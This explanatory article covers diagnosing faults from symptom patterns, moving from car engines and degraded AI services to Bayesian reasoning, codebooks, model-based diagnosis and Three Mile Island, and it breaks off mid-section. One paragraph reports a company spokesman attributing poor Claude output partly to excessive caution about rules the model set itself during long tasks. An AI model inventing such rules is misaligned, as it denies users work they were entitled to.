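# Diagnosing failures of deployed AI systems from patterns of symptoms

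## Alarms, symptoms, triggers and faults

Fault diagnosis means using readings from a system to work out what is wrong inside it. Mechanics, doctors and power-plant operators do this, as do engineers who run AI models as public services. For these engineers, the first sign of a defect may be just a vague complaint from users that the answers have got worse.

Much of the vocabulary comes from control engineering. An indicator is any reading about a system, such as a meter reading, a log count, a test score or a rate of complaints. An alarm is a signal that comes on automatically when one indicator crosses a set limit or a few together meet a fixed rule. A symptom is an indicator that has left its normal value, whether or not it has an alarm. A fault is the defect or wrong state that produces the symptoms. These definitions are close to those in *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*,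 a list from the International Federation of Automatic Control, which defines a symptom as "a change of an observable quantity from normal behavior". The list reserves "failure" for a permanent loss of function. Writers on AI use the word more loosely, for a service that still runs but gives bad results, which suits systems that seldom stop outright.

### The check-engine light

A car's check-engine light is an alarm. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Frequent Questions*, it can come on because of a loose fuel cap, which wastes petrol, or an engine misfire, which can permanently damage the engine. A driver who knows only that the light is on cannot tell which it is. The car's computer also stores a trouble code, but according to Consumer Reports' *What Does the Check Engine Light Look Like*, the code typically just points toward the problem, and a professional still has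 to find it.

Suppose the car also smells of rotten eggs and accelerates badly. According to the Cars.com article *Why Does My Car Smell Like Rotten Eggs?*, the most likely cause of the smell is a failed catalytic converter, the part of the exhaust system that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. A leaking battery, leaking transmission fluid or bad petrol can smell much the same. Weak acceleration has many causes too. Jalopnik's *How To Tell If Your Catalytic Converter Is Clogged* explains that a clogged converter can be one of them, because it holds back the exhaust gas and the back pressure reduces the engine's power. A clogged converter therefore accounts for the light, the smell and the lost power together. A loose fuel cap accounts only for the light and a leaking battery only for the smell, so a driver who blamed those two would need another fault to explain the acceleration.

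A symptom pattern includes which indicators are abnormal, which stay normal, and the order, place and timing of the changes. An egg smell under the bonnet suggests a battery problem, while the smell from a faulty catalytic converter is strongest at the tailpipe. Another Cars.com article, *What Are Common Catalytic Converter Problems?* (2014), adds the colour of the smoke, which is usually white for leaking coolant, blue or grey for burning oil, and black for too much petrol. Timing also matters, because white smoke just after a cold start is often only water burning off. These signs are useful because the electronic diagnostic test that narrows down a misfire typically does not reveal a bad head gasket or worn piston rings.

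A system can give normal readings even when part of it is broken. *Frequent Questions* explains that a car with a broken emissions part can pass a tailpipe test because other parts, such as the converter, compensate for it until they begin to malfunction too.

A trigger is the event that starts a failure. If the driver hits a kerb and crushes the muffler, the impact is the trigger and the crushed muffler is the fault. The impact is over in a second, but the crushed muffler keeps raising the pressure and temperature inside the converter. People often infer a trigger from timing alone. A driver who first noticed the smell after filling up may blame the petrol, even though worn spark plugs had been sending unburned fuel into the converter for months.

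It can also be hard to decide how far back a diagnosis should go, as with the spark plugs. If a mechanic replaces the converter but doesn't repair the engine, the engine will destroy the new converter too. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on running large online services, notes that "one person's symptom is another person's cause." An exhaust specialist may treat the ruined converter as the fault when an engine specialist would see it as a symptom. Google's engineers use "root cause" for a defect whose repair gives confidence that the event will not happen again in the same way, and they accept that one incident may have several.

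### Three practices that share the word "symptom"

A mechanic who considers the warning light, the smell and the loss of power together is inferring a cause from a pattern of symptoms. The diagnosis succeeds if the mechanic names the right fault.

A blinking check-engine light is more urgent than a steady one because it usually means a misfire severe enough to damage the catalytic converter. Consumer Reports advises drivers to reduce speed and load, for instance by no longer towing a trailer, before anyone has looked for the cause. The advice is the same whether the misfire comes from a worn spark plug or a fuel problem. Nuclear plants apply the same idea in symptom-based procedures, which are emergency instructions that operators choose based on instrument readings and can follow before they know what has broken.

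Software engineers use the word "symptom" in a rule about when to page an engineer. Ewaschuk's *My Philosophy on Alerting*, based on his years as a reliability engineer at Google, recommends "symptom-based monitoring", which means sending an alert when users' queries fail, but not merely because a database server is down, since another server may have taken over. He makes exceptions for dangers that show no early harm, such as a disk about to fill up. His use of "symptom" is narrower than the engineering term, since he counts a dead database server as a cause, while someone diagnosing the system would call it a symptom.

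Evidence that one of these practices works doesn't necessarily show that the others do. When operators keep a reactor cool by following symptom-based procedures, their success doesn't show that they knew what was wrong, because the procedures are designed to work without a diagnosis. A team that gets fewer false alerts by watching for harm to users still has to find the fault after each true one. Google favours alerts on user-visible harm, but it reports "only limited success with complex dependency hierarchies" and avoids monitoring systems that try to detect causes automatically. The practices can work together, though. Ewaschuk suggests printing all active internal alarms beneath the user-facing alert, so that the engineer on duty can see at once that failing pages coincide with, say, an unreachable section of the user database.

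### Where a fault in an AI system can lie

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a deployed AI system as a combination of a model, data, software, tools, memory, human oversight and links to other systems. Separating the system into six layers helps in tracing a fault.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and every copy of a model version has the same faults in them. The serving layer is the chips and programs that use the weights to compute each answer. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic's account of failures affecting its Claude models and their causes, describes a fault in this layer. The weights were sound, but a defect in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

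Routing decides which server or model receives a request. In the same weeks, Anthropic's routing sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Routing can also change an answer by design. Google's Gemini app may choose a model based on the difficulty of the task, and paying users who reach certain limits can continue on a lighter model, according to Centrum.cz's *Google má problém*. The article also reports a readers' poll in which more than 60% of over 1,200 self-selected voters said Gemini had got worse, but it notes that there is no proof that routing is the reason.

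The harness is the software that supplies the model with its instructions, conversation history and tools. It includes the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model. In spring 2026, three changes to the harness degraded Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and users found the product less intelligent, according to The Decoder. On 26 March it shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier thinking, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added an instruction to be brief, which Anthropic found hurt code quality in combination with other prompt changes. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that "the models themselves were not to blame."

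Tools and outside data are another layer. Pan and colleagues imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, and no single component appears to have failed.

The last layer is the users, whose standards can change while the system stays the same. In a study covered by Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed over 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024, and visitors to a comparison site may behave differently from paying customers. Even so, a rising complaint rate is not enough on its own to establish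 that anything has broken.

### Why users see only "worse answers"

Faults in a chatbot mostly show up as text, whereas a car's show up as smoke, smell, noise and heat, which are easy to tell apart. A language model writes by repeatedly picking a next word from a set of probabilities, and it keeps doing so when half the conversation history is missing or a document it was given is outdated. The result is usually still grammatical and plausible. Answers also vary from one attempt to the next when nothing is wrong, so a single bad answer is weak evidence of a fault. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The 2026 changes affected different users on different schedules, and together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Some faults do have distinctive symptoms, such as a 2025 bug that put Thai or Chinese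 characters into English answers.

When the text gives no clue to the cause, users supply their own. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports that several accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging their work. Anthropic's spokesman denied this and attributed the problems to a mixture of ordinary mistakes, excessive caution about rules the model had set itself during long tasks, an error in the first two days of one model's service, and limits the company had intentionally placed on some research abilities of a later version. The spokesman is an interested party, but each of these explanations is compatible with the poor work that users saw.

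Ordinary monitoring seldom helps, because it checks only whether an answer arrived. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, separates loud failures from silent ones. Loud failures produce error codes, crashes or timeouts. When error rates rose in conversations with GPT-6 in November 2026, OpenAI fixed the problem in about 49 minutes, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Глобальний збій у ChatGPT* (2026). Silent failures return a success code and pass every standard health check, but the content is wrong. *FailureAtlas* argues that silent failures are under-reported because nobody has built ways to detect them. This is plausible, though the catalogue contains only two silent failures.

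An alarm for wrong content needs an independent way to determine what the right content is. An evaluation, a fixed set of tests for scoring a model, provides this only for the questions in the set. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from a changed prompt, and that its staff were using different builds of Claude Code from its customers. A score can also stay level while something it doesn't measure deteriorates sharply. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five measurement periods while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. No standard metric in the study detected more than two of the seven kinds of failure it covered.

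*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what catches such failures. It follows 22 incidents in one continuously running AI agent system, whose 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks all kept passing through most of the incidents. According to the follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a person reading the output as a user would made about 70% of the discoveries, for instance by noticing that a digest "looked shallow". The sample comes from a single system and consists of failures that the tests had missed, so it cannot show how often tests succeed. The developers then replaced the human reader with a second language model. It found real regressions but also had ten silent failures of its own during development, including two in which it confidently reported a fault in a mechanism that was working properly.

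### The claim and the evidence for it

A symptom pattern may identify a fault better than a single alarm or a presumed trigger does, but this needs testing. Control engineers have long believed that a pattern is better than a single alarm. Isermann, in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, writes that checking individual measurements against limits usually does not allow a diagnosis. That is an expert's premise, and a test would have to compare how often investigators name the right fault with the whole pattern and without it. The test must also treat the presumed trigger fairly, since asking what else changed at the same time is a standard and often productive step in debugging. The claim could fail if different faults produce the same readings, or if several faults overlap and their symptoms mix. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers had many symptoms to work from, but the reports "didn't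 point to any single cause".

Probability theory and the mathematics of diagnosis show when several indicators can distinguish faults that a single alarm cannot. Accident investigations, such as those into the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, record what operators saw and how they interpreted it. In simulator experiments, researchers present trained crews with a fault known to the researchers and measure whether the crews find it. Field measurements from hospitals, process plants and cloud services count how many alarms people receive and how many require action. Postmortems of degraded AI services connect users' complaints with faults that engineers later confirmed. Incident reports and controlled tests on misbehaving models examine whether an apparent motive or defect persists when the model's circumstances change. Fault surveys measure which faults occur in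 practice, and tests of automated diagnosis measure how often a program identifies the right fault from recorded readings.

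## Theory: what several indicators show that one alarm cannot

### One alarm and the base rate

Suppose an AI service has a fault on one day in a hundred. A monitoring program raises an alarm on 90% of the days with a fault, but also on 5% of the days without one. Over 10,000 days, the service has a fault on 100 days, and the program raises an alarm on 90 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 days without a fault. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, so an engineer who knows only that the alarm has sounded should put the probability of a fault at about 15%.

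Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of rates. If F is the fault and A is the alarm, then

P(F given A) = P(F) × P(A given F) ÷ P(A)

where P(A) covers true and false alarms together. P(F) is the base rate, meaning how often a fault occurs before anyone consults an indicator. With more than one indicator, the rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

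The likelihood ratio compares how often a reading occurs when there is a fault with how often it occurs when there is none. For this alarm it is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 99 and rise to 18 to 99, which is again a probability of about 15%.

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such cases by intuition. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the true cases.

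Axelsson then applies the rule to programs that detect intrusions on a computer network. He assumes a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and gave a false alarm for only one in 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alarms would be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Missing some intrusions has a much smaller effect. In the better case, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. These figures are assumed, but the arithmetic applies to any rare fault.

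A person who receives such alarms has no good fixed policy. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is costly when most signals are false, while ignoring them makes the detector useless. More information about each alarm can help the person decide which ones to act on.

### Adding a second and third indicator

Suppose the engineer has a second indicator with the same 90% and 5% rates. The two likelihood ratios multiply if the indicators are independent, meaning that once we know whether there is a fault, knowing one reading doesn't help predict the other. A real fault tends to set off both indicators, but their false alarms must coincide only by chance.

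| Readings | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 18 | 15% |
| Two independent alarms | 324 | 77% |
| Three independent alarms | 5,832 | 98% |
| Two alarms, one merely repeating the other | 18 | 15% |
| One alarm, with a second independent indicator normal | 1.9 | 2% |

Requiring two indicators to go off together reduces false alarms. Each has a 5% chance of going off on a day when nothing is wrong, but if their false alarms are independent, both go off on only 0.25% of such days. Hospital scores that combine several vital signs are based on the same idea.

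If two dashboards draw on the same error log, the second will raise an alarm whenever the first does, whether or not anything is wrong. Seeing both alarms therefore gives the engineer no more evidence of a failure than seeing one.

A normal reading is also evidence, which an engineer will miss by looking only at the indicators that have gone off. The second indicator reads normal on 10% of bad days and 95% of good ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. A normal reading therefore lowers the probability of a fault to about 2%, well below its value given the alarm alone.

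### From whether there is a fault to which one

So far the calculation has only two outcomes, a fault or no fault. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, an earlier version of his article, Axelsson (1999) points out that intrusions come in many kinds and that a detector may respond to several of them. Choosing among them is "not a binary but an n-valued problem". The same is true of faults. If a routing error and a changed system prompt both raise complaints by the same amount, a rise in complaints has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. It can convince an engineer that something is wrong, but it doesn't favour either explanation.

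A recent update is worth considering as evidence of a fault, but it may also fail to identify the cause. If one update in ten introduces a fault, the base rate on the day of an update is 10% instead of 1%, and a single alarm then raises the probability of a fault to 67%. But if the update changed both the routing and the prompt, its timing doesn't show which change caused the fault.

Engineers of communications networks faced this problem early, because one broken component can set off many alarms elsewhere. In *A Coding Approach to Event Correlation*, Kliger, Yemini and colleagues proposed treating each fault as a message and its symptoms as the code for that message. The engineer draws up a table with one row for each fault, putting a 1 under each symptom the fault should cause and a 0 under the others. Diagnosis then means finding the row with the smallest Hamming distance from the observed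 readings, which is the row that differs from them in the fewest places. Engineers now call this method the codebook approach, and the group published another article on it, *High speed and robust event correlation* (Yemini, Kliger and colleagues, 1996).

The following codebook for an AI service is invented for illustration, though its faults resemble some that Anthropic reported in 2025 and 2026.

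| Fault | Requests on wrong servers | Foreign characters in English answers | Repeated questions or work | Trouble grows with conversation length | Changed tone from the first reply | More complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted word selection | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lost conversation history | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Changed system prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

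Suppose the engineers observe 001001, meaning that the model is repeating itself and complaints are up, but everything else looks normal. This pattern differs from the row for lost history only in the fourth indicator, because lost history should also make the trouble grow with the length of the conversation. It differs from each of the other rows in two places. Lost history is therefore the nearest match, and the engineers would want to know why the fourth indicator stayed normal. Perhaps they had too few long conversations to see a trend.

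If only complaints have gone up, the row is 000001. This differs in one place from the rows for a routing error, corrupted word selection and a changed prompt, and also from 000000, which means no fault. The complaints might be a false alarm, or a real fault might have failed to show its other symptom. Kliger and colleagues say that the choice between these readings depends on whether lost or false symptoms are more common, and they let the engineer weight the two kinds of error differently. But no weighting will separate the three faults, and a team whose only indicator is the complaint rate always has this problem.

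The last column contains a 1 in every row, so it does not distinguish one fault from another. It still helps show that there is a fault, which is all a user-facing alert needs to do.

### When two faults fit better than one

A reading of 110001 is harder to interpret. Some requests are on the wrong servers, foreign characters are appearing and complaints are up. The reading differs by one digit from the pattern for a routing error and by one digit from the pattern for corrupted word selection, but both faults together would produce exactly 110001.

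The double fault can fit the symptoms exactly and still be less probable than a single fault. Suppose each fault occurs independently with a base rate of 1%, and each symptom has the same 90% and 5% rates as before. A routing error alone requires one false symptom, which happens 5% of the time, while the double fault requires a second fault, which happens 1% of the time. Each single fault is therefore about five times as probable as the pair. If the engineers recheck the answers and reduce the chance of a false symptom to below 1%, the pair becomes more probable than either fault alone. The most probable explanation thus depends on how reliable the indicators are, which matching by distance leaves out.

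A table of ones and zeros also leaves out how likely a fault is to cause each of its symptoms. Kliger and colleagues give an example of two faults with identical rows. The first causes one symptom 80% of the time and another 30% of the time, while the second causes them 50% and 90% of the time. The first fault would therefore produce both symptoms together 24% of the time, and the second 45% of the time. When both symptoms appear, the second fault is almost twice as likely to be the cause if the faults are equally common, but the first is more likely if it is three times as common as the second.

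### How many indicators a codebook needs

Adding columns helps only if they separate faults. Kliger and colleagues show a table of six faults and twenty symptoms in which three symptoms are enough to tell all six faults apart. With only those three, though, some rows differ in a single place, so one lost or false symptom can lead to the wrong fault. With six well-chosen symptoms, every pair of rows differs in at least three places, so the method can correct any single error. In the invented AI table, the row for lost history differs from every other row in three places, but the other rows differ from each other in only two. That is why 001001 had one nearest row and 110001 had two.

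The group tested the method on a computer model of a satellite communications network with about 9,500 possible faults and 6,000 symptoms. They removed up to 20% of the symptoms at random. When the rows differed in more than three places, the program named the wrong fault less than 5% of the time, so a pattern can still identify a fault when a good deal of the data is missing. Because the test used a model, it doesn't show how often the rows themselves would be wrong in a real network.

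Doctors have used tables of diseases and symptoms too. *SymptomWise* (Henry, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns a patient's description into a row of ones and zeros and ranks the diseases on a fixed list. A symptom can count more towards one disease than another. On 42 written cases in child neurology, the program ranked the diagnosis agreed by four neurologists first in 30 cases (71%) and in the top five in 37 (88%). Experts wrote the cases, and nobody checked the diagnoses against patients' later outcomes. The developers keep the scoring formula secret. The result is encouraging for matching on a whole row of symptoms, but the study compared the program with neurologists, not with diagnosis from one symptom.

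### Reasoning from a model of the system

A codebook requires someone to know in advance what each fault looks like. Another approach starts from how the system behaves when it works. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) explains this approach with a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. Multipliers M1 and M2 feed adder A1, and M2 and M3 feed adder A2. With the inputs in the example, each multiplier should give 6 and each adder 12. An engineer measures 10 at A1 and 12 at A2.

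The 10 is wrong, so A1, M1 and M2 cannot all be working. De Kleer and Williams call such a set a conflict. At first sight, any one of the three could be faulty.

The correct reading at A2 rules out M2 as the only faulty component. To make A1 show 10, M2 would have to send 4 instead of 6. But M2 sends the same number to A2, which would then also show 10, and A2 shows 12. So if M2 is faulty, either A2 or M3 must be faulty too. This gives a second conflict, because A1, A2, M1 and M3 cannot all be working.

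Four explanations are left:

- A1 alone
- M1 alone
- M2 and A2 together
- M2 and M3 together

Each diagnosis contains at least one part from each conflict and no part it could do without. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, proved that looking for such sets is a general way to find diagnoses. He defines a diagnosis as a set of parts such that, if those parts are faulty and all the others are normal, the observations are consistent with the description of the system, and no part can be dropped from the set without losing that consistency. Two diagnoses of the same failure can therefore differ in size, with two parts in one and a single part in the other. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) still describes diagnoses as minimal sets that include a member of every conflict.

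The approach works better than the codebook when a part fails in a new way. The engineer doesn't need a list of the ways a multiplier can fail, because any output that isn't the product of its inputs counts as evidence of a fault. Reiter contrasts this with diagnosis from experience, which uses rules such as "in 90% of these cases, such and such components have failed".

This method is harder to apply to a language model than to a circuit. A multiplier that gives 4 for two times three is broken, but a working chatbot sometimes gives a bad answer. Engineers would have to describe normal behaviour as a rate, such as the share of test questions the service gets right, and treat a large departure from that rate as a conflict. Some parts of the service can still be checked exactly, as a circuit can. For example, a program can check whether the full conversation history reached the model.

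### Choosing the next test

With four explanations left, the engineer has to measure something else. de Kleer and Williams choose the measurement that is expected to leave the least uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each explanation and the sum covers all of them. Entropy is highest when all the explanations are equally probable and close to zero when one is almost certain. For each possible measurement, their program works out the possible results, how probable each is, and how much entropy would remain after it. It then picks the measurement with the lowest average.

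If each part of the circuit has a 1% chance of being faulty, then after the two readings there is about a 48% chance that only A1 is faulty and about the same chance that only M1 is. The best next step is to measure the output of M1, which should be 4 if M1 is faulty and 6 if A1 is. Measuring the output of M3 would be almost useless, since both leading explanations predict 6 there.

Base rates also affect where to measure. If four components are connected in a row and the final output is wrong, the best place to measure is normally the middle, because either result rules out half the components. If the first component is two and a half times as likely to fail as the others, de Kleer and Williams find that measuring just after it is slightly better.

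The engineers who observed 110001 can use the same method. Under the rates assumed above, a routing error alone and corrupted word selection alone each have a probability of about 45%, and both faults together have about 9%. Reading more complaints would not help distinguish these explanations, because all three predict complaints. The engineers could instead resend the affected requests through servers known to be correct. If the foreign characters disappear, word selection is probably sound. If they remain, word selection is at fault, and the engineers still need to check the routing separately.

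The method looks only one step ahead and treats every measurement as equally easy, but a log search may take a minute, while rolling back an update may take hours and disrupt users. Siddiqi and Huang also note that the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of components, although they report that choosing tests by entropy generally works well.

A test can also add explanations that were not on the short list. In the same circuit, two of the four explanations predict that M2 is giving 6 and the other two predict 4. Reiter considers what happens if an engineer measures 5 instead. All four explanations fail, and four new ones replace them, each with three faulty parts. He proves that, when every explanation makes a definite prediction about the test, any new explanation must involve more than one fault. An engineer who assumes a single fault can therefore safely keep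 halving the list, provided the assumption is true.

### Faults missing from the list

Every observed pattern has a nearest row in the codebook, even when the codebook has no row for the real fault. Suppose an update gives the AI service an outdated set of documents. Complaints increase, and the model keeps recommending steps that users have already tried. The engineers observe 001001, and the nearest row is the one for lost conversation history. They could reject any pattern that differs from its nearest row in too many places, but this one differs in only one, so they would accept it. They would find the mistake only by testing the diagnosis, for example by checking whether the model had received the whole conversation.

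Axelsson describes a similar trade-off in computer security. Programs that look for the signatures of known attacks have difficulty detecting unknown ones. Programs that flag anything unusual can detect a new attack, but they don't identify what it is. A list of known faults is therefore more useful for identifying a fault than a list of normal behaviour, which is better for detecting that something is wrong.

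Reasoning from a model can also miss faults. Reiter acknowledges that his theory requires a fixed list of components that might fail. It cannot handle a bridge fault, in which two wires that should be separate touch, because the accidental connection isn't on the list. An AI service can fail in a similar way when two changes that are harmless separately cause harm together.

The opposite error also occurs. Henry and colleagues report that their program classified at least one normal bodily pattern as a disease, because its list consists mostly of diseases. A list of faults therefore also needs an entry for normal operation.

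### Indicators that depend on each other

Real indicators usually fall somewhere between perfect copies and full independence. Suppose a second alarm copies the first half of the time and gives an independent reading the rest of the time. When both go off, the probability of a fault is about 25%, much closer to the 15% for one alarm than to the 77% for two independent ones. An engineer who multiplies the likelihood ratios as if the alarms were independent will be far too confident, and each added alarm will make the overconfidence worse.

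Before building the codebook, Kliger and colleagues remove any symptom caused only by another symptom, since it carries no further information about the fault. This works when engineers know how the symptoms cause one another. Dependence is harder to handle when the connection is hidden, for example when several quality scores for an AI service all come from the same grading model. If that model changes, every score can drop while the service stays the same.

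Faults can also depend on each other. De Kleer and Williams assume that components fail independently, and say that allowing for dependence would require a lot of data. If faults are independent, two with base rates of 1% occur together once in 10,000 cases. If a single update often introduces both, they occur together far more often, and the single-fault explanations for 110001 lose much of their advantage.

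### Baselines that change

Every 1 in a codebook depends on someone's idea of normal, which can become outdated. If users become harder to please, for example, complaints rise even without a fault. Suppose normal shifts like this for all three independent indicators in the earlier example, so that each goes off on 20% of days without a fault instead of 5%. When all three go off, the probability of a fault is now about 48%, but an engineer who still uses the old rates will believe it is 98%.

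Axelsson warned in 1999 that fixed rules for detecting intrusions cannot adapt when ordinary traffic changes, and that making a rule broader to catch more attacks increases the risk of false alarms. The rows of a codebook can also go out of date. Kliger and colleagues point out that a wrong entry looks like a false or missing symptom every time the fault occurs, whereas random errors appear only some of the time. Engineers who keep records of past diagnoses can therefore find and correct the wrong entry. However, they need the same fault to occur several times, and a fast-changing AI service may change again before it does.

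The circuit method assumes even more stability. De Kleer and Williams suppose that a quantity stays the same once measured, which rules out intermittent faults. A fault that affects only some requests, or that comes and goes as the service moves traffic between servers, breaks this assumption. Engineers then have to compare readings from the same requests and the same period, or they may combine symptoms that never occurred together.

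### When one reading should decide

The strength of the evidence from a pattern depends on its likelihood ratio, not on how many readings it contains. Suppose one indicator detects 90% of faults and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 good days. Its likelihood ratio is 9,000, and one alarm from it makes a fault about 99% probable. Alarms from three of the ordinary indicators together make a fault only 98% probable.

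A reading that settles a question by itself usually comes from looking at the suspected part directly. De Kleer and Williams mention in a footnote that an engineer can sometimes see a crack or a burn mark on a component. In an AI service, engineers might compare the system prompt in use with the approved version and find a paragraph missing. They could conclude that the prompt had changed without checking the complaint rate, but they would still need to show that the missing paragraph caused the bad answers, perhaps by putting it back.

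A single reading can also overturn a diagnosis that fits all the others. In the circuit, the engineer measures M1 and finds a correct 6. The probability that A1 is the only fault is now 94%, and no other explanation reaches 1%. de Kleer and Williams suggest that it is reasonable to stop measuring at around 90%, or higher if a mistake would have serious consequences. The engineer instead measures M2 and finds 4 instead of 6, so M2 must be faulty. One more measurement shows that A2 must be faulty too. The probability that these two are the only faults is 97%, and the probability that A1 is faulty falls back to its original 1%. A2 had shown the right answer because it added 2 too much, which cancelled the 2 missing from M2's output.

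The 94% was calculated correctly from the available evidence, and A1 would have been at fault in most such cases. Whether to take one more measurement depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong diagnosis would be.

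## Accident investigations in which alarms misled

On 28 March 1979, the operators of the second reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania believed that a relief valve had closed. It was open, and the reactor's cooling water was escaping through it. The operators could have checked by shutting a backup valve in the same line, but nobody did so for more than two hours, and by then the fuel had begun to fail.

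The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hired specialists in equipment design and human error to find out why. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980) reconstructs the first 150 minutes of the accident. The specialists built a full-size copy of the control room from 280 photographs of its panels, and members of the crew walked through their actions in it. Together with the crew's testimony and the plant's records, the reconstruction gives an unusually full picture of what the operators could see.

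### An open valve and an unlit lamp

A reactor of this type heats water in a closed loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. Steam generators pass the heat to a separate supply of water, which turns to steam and drives a turbine. A tank connected to the loop, called the pressurizer, holds water with a cushion of steam above it. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens.

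At 36 seconds after 4 a.m., with the plant at 97% power, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The trigger was probably water that had leaked into the compressed-air system controlling some nearby valves, which had happened at least twice before. The turbine shut down, heat built up in the loop, and the pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi), about 100 above normal. The relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down, leaving only the heat from radioactive decay. At 13 seconds, the pressure had fallen to the point where the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open, which turned a routine shutdown into an accident.

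The panel had a single red lamp for the valve. It came on when the control system sent the valve an electrical signal to open and went out when the signal stopped, whether or not the valve had moved. When the lamp went out, the crew thought the valve was shut. Malone and colleagues point out that this design broke two rules in a US military standard: an unlit lamp should never mean that something is finished or in order, and a display should show the state of the equipment, not just what someone has switched.

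No instrument showed the flow through the valve, so the crew could judge it only from the temperature of the drain pipe. One emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) as the sign of an open valve, and another required operators to shut the backup valve at 130°F (54°C). But a slight valve leak had kept the pipe hot for some time, and the reading had been above its limit so often that the crew no longer treated it as a symptom. Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered earlier readings of just over 200°F. He recalled seeing about 230°F during the accident and assumed that the pipe was still cooling after the valve had briefly opened. The recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C).

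### Rising water and falling pressure

The control room had no gauge for the amount of water around the core. Operators inferred it from the water level in the pressurizer, and they had learned that the core was covered as long as the pressurizer had water in it.

Two minutes into the accident, the pressure fell to 1,640 psi, and two pumps automatically began to inject about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. The water level in the pressurizer kept rising. The operators had been trained never to let this tank fill completely, which they called "going solid", because the pressure then becomes hard to control. About two and a half minutes after the injection began, they stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Frederick, one of the two control room operators, later testified that the rising level made him think the injection "was excessive".

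The gauge was probably accurate, but the water level in the pressurizer no longer showed how much water was in the loop. As steam escaped through a hole at the top of this tank, water moved up into it from the loop. Five and a half minutes into the accident, the pressure fell low enough for the water in the reactor to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed more water into the pressurizer. The crew saw the high level and began deliberately draining the loop, which was already losing water. In the first 100 minutes, the loop lost about 32,000 gallons (121,000 litres), more than a third of its capacity.

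The emergency procedure for a loss of coolant listed two symptoms, low pressure and a low pressurizer level. The crew had low pressure but a high level, so comparing their readings with the listed pattern led them to wrongly rule out a loss of coolant. In codebook terms, the row for a leak contained a wrong entry, at least for a leak at the top of the pressurizer.

A table drawn up with a correct understanding of the plant gives a different result.

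| Reading | Too much water | A leak as the procedure described it | Relief valve stuck open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure falls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pressurizer level is high | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drain pipe stays hot | No | No | Yes |
| Water collects in the reactor building | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coolant pumps shake, because steam is passing through them | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the stuck valve explains every row, but the readings arrived at different times. An alarm for high water in the reactor building's sump came on after about 11 minutes. At 15 minutes a safety disc burst on the tank that collects water from the relief valve, and at about 20 minutes the count of neutrons in the core rose above normal, another sign of steam among the fuel rods. A worker in a neighbouring building then phoned to report more than six feet of water in the sump. Frederick confirmed this on the computer and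 recommended switching off the sump pumps, because he did not know where the water was coming from. The coolant pumps began to vibrate severely after about an hour.

The position of the instruments made the pattern harder to see. The plant's procedure for a failed pressurizer system listed the pressure and temperature of the collecting tank among the main symptoms of a failed relief valve. Those gauges were on a panel outside the main operating area and had no chart recorder, so an operator who walked round to them could see the current values but not whether they were rising.

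### A wrong diagnosis that passed a test

The crew had other problems to explain. Closed valves kept emergency water from the steam generators, and a yellow maintenance tag covered the light for one valve. After eight minutes, an operator found the valves closed and opened them. Faults in another part of the water system occupied the shift supervisor and one operator for most of the first hour.

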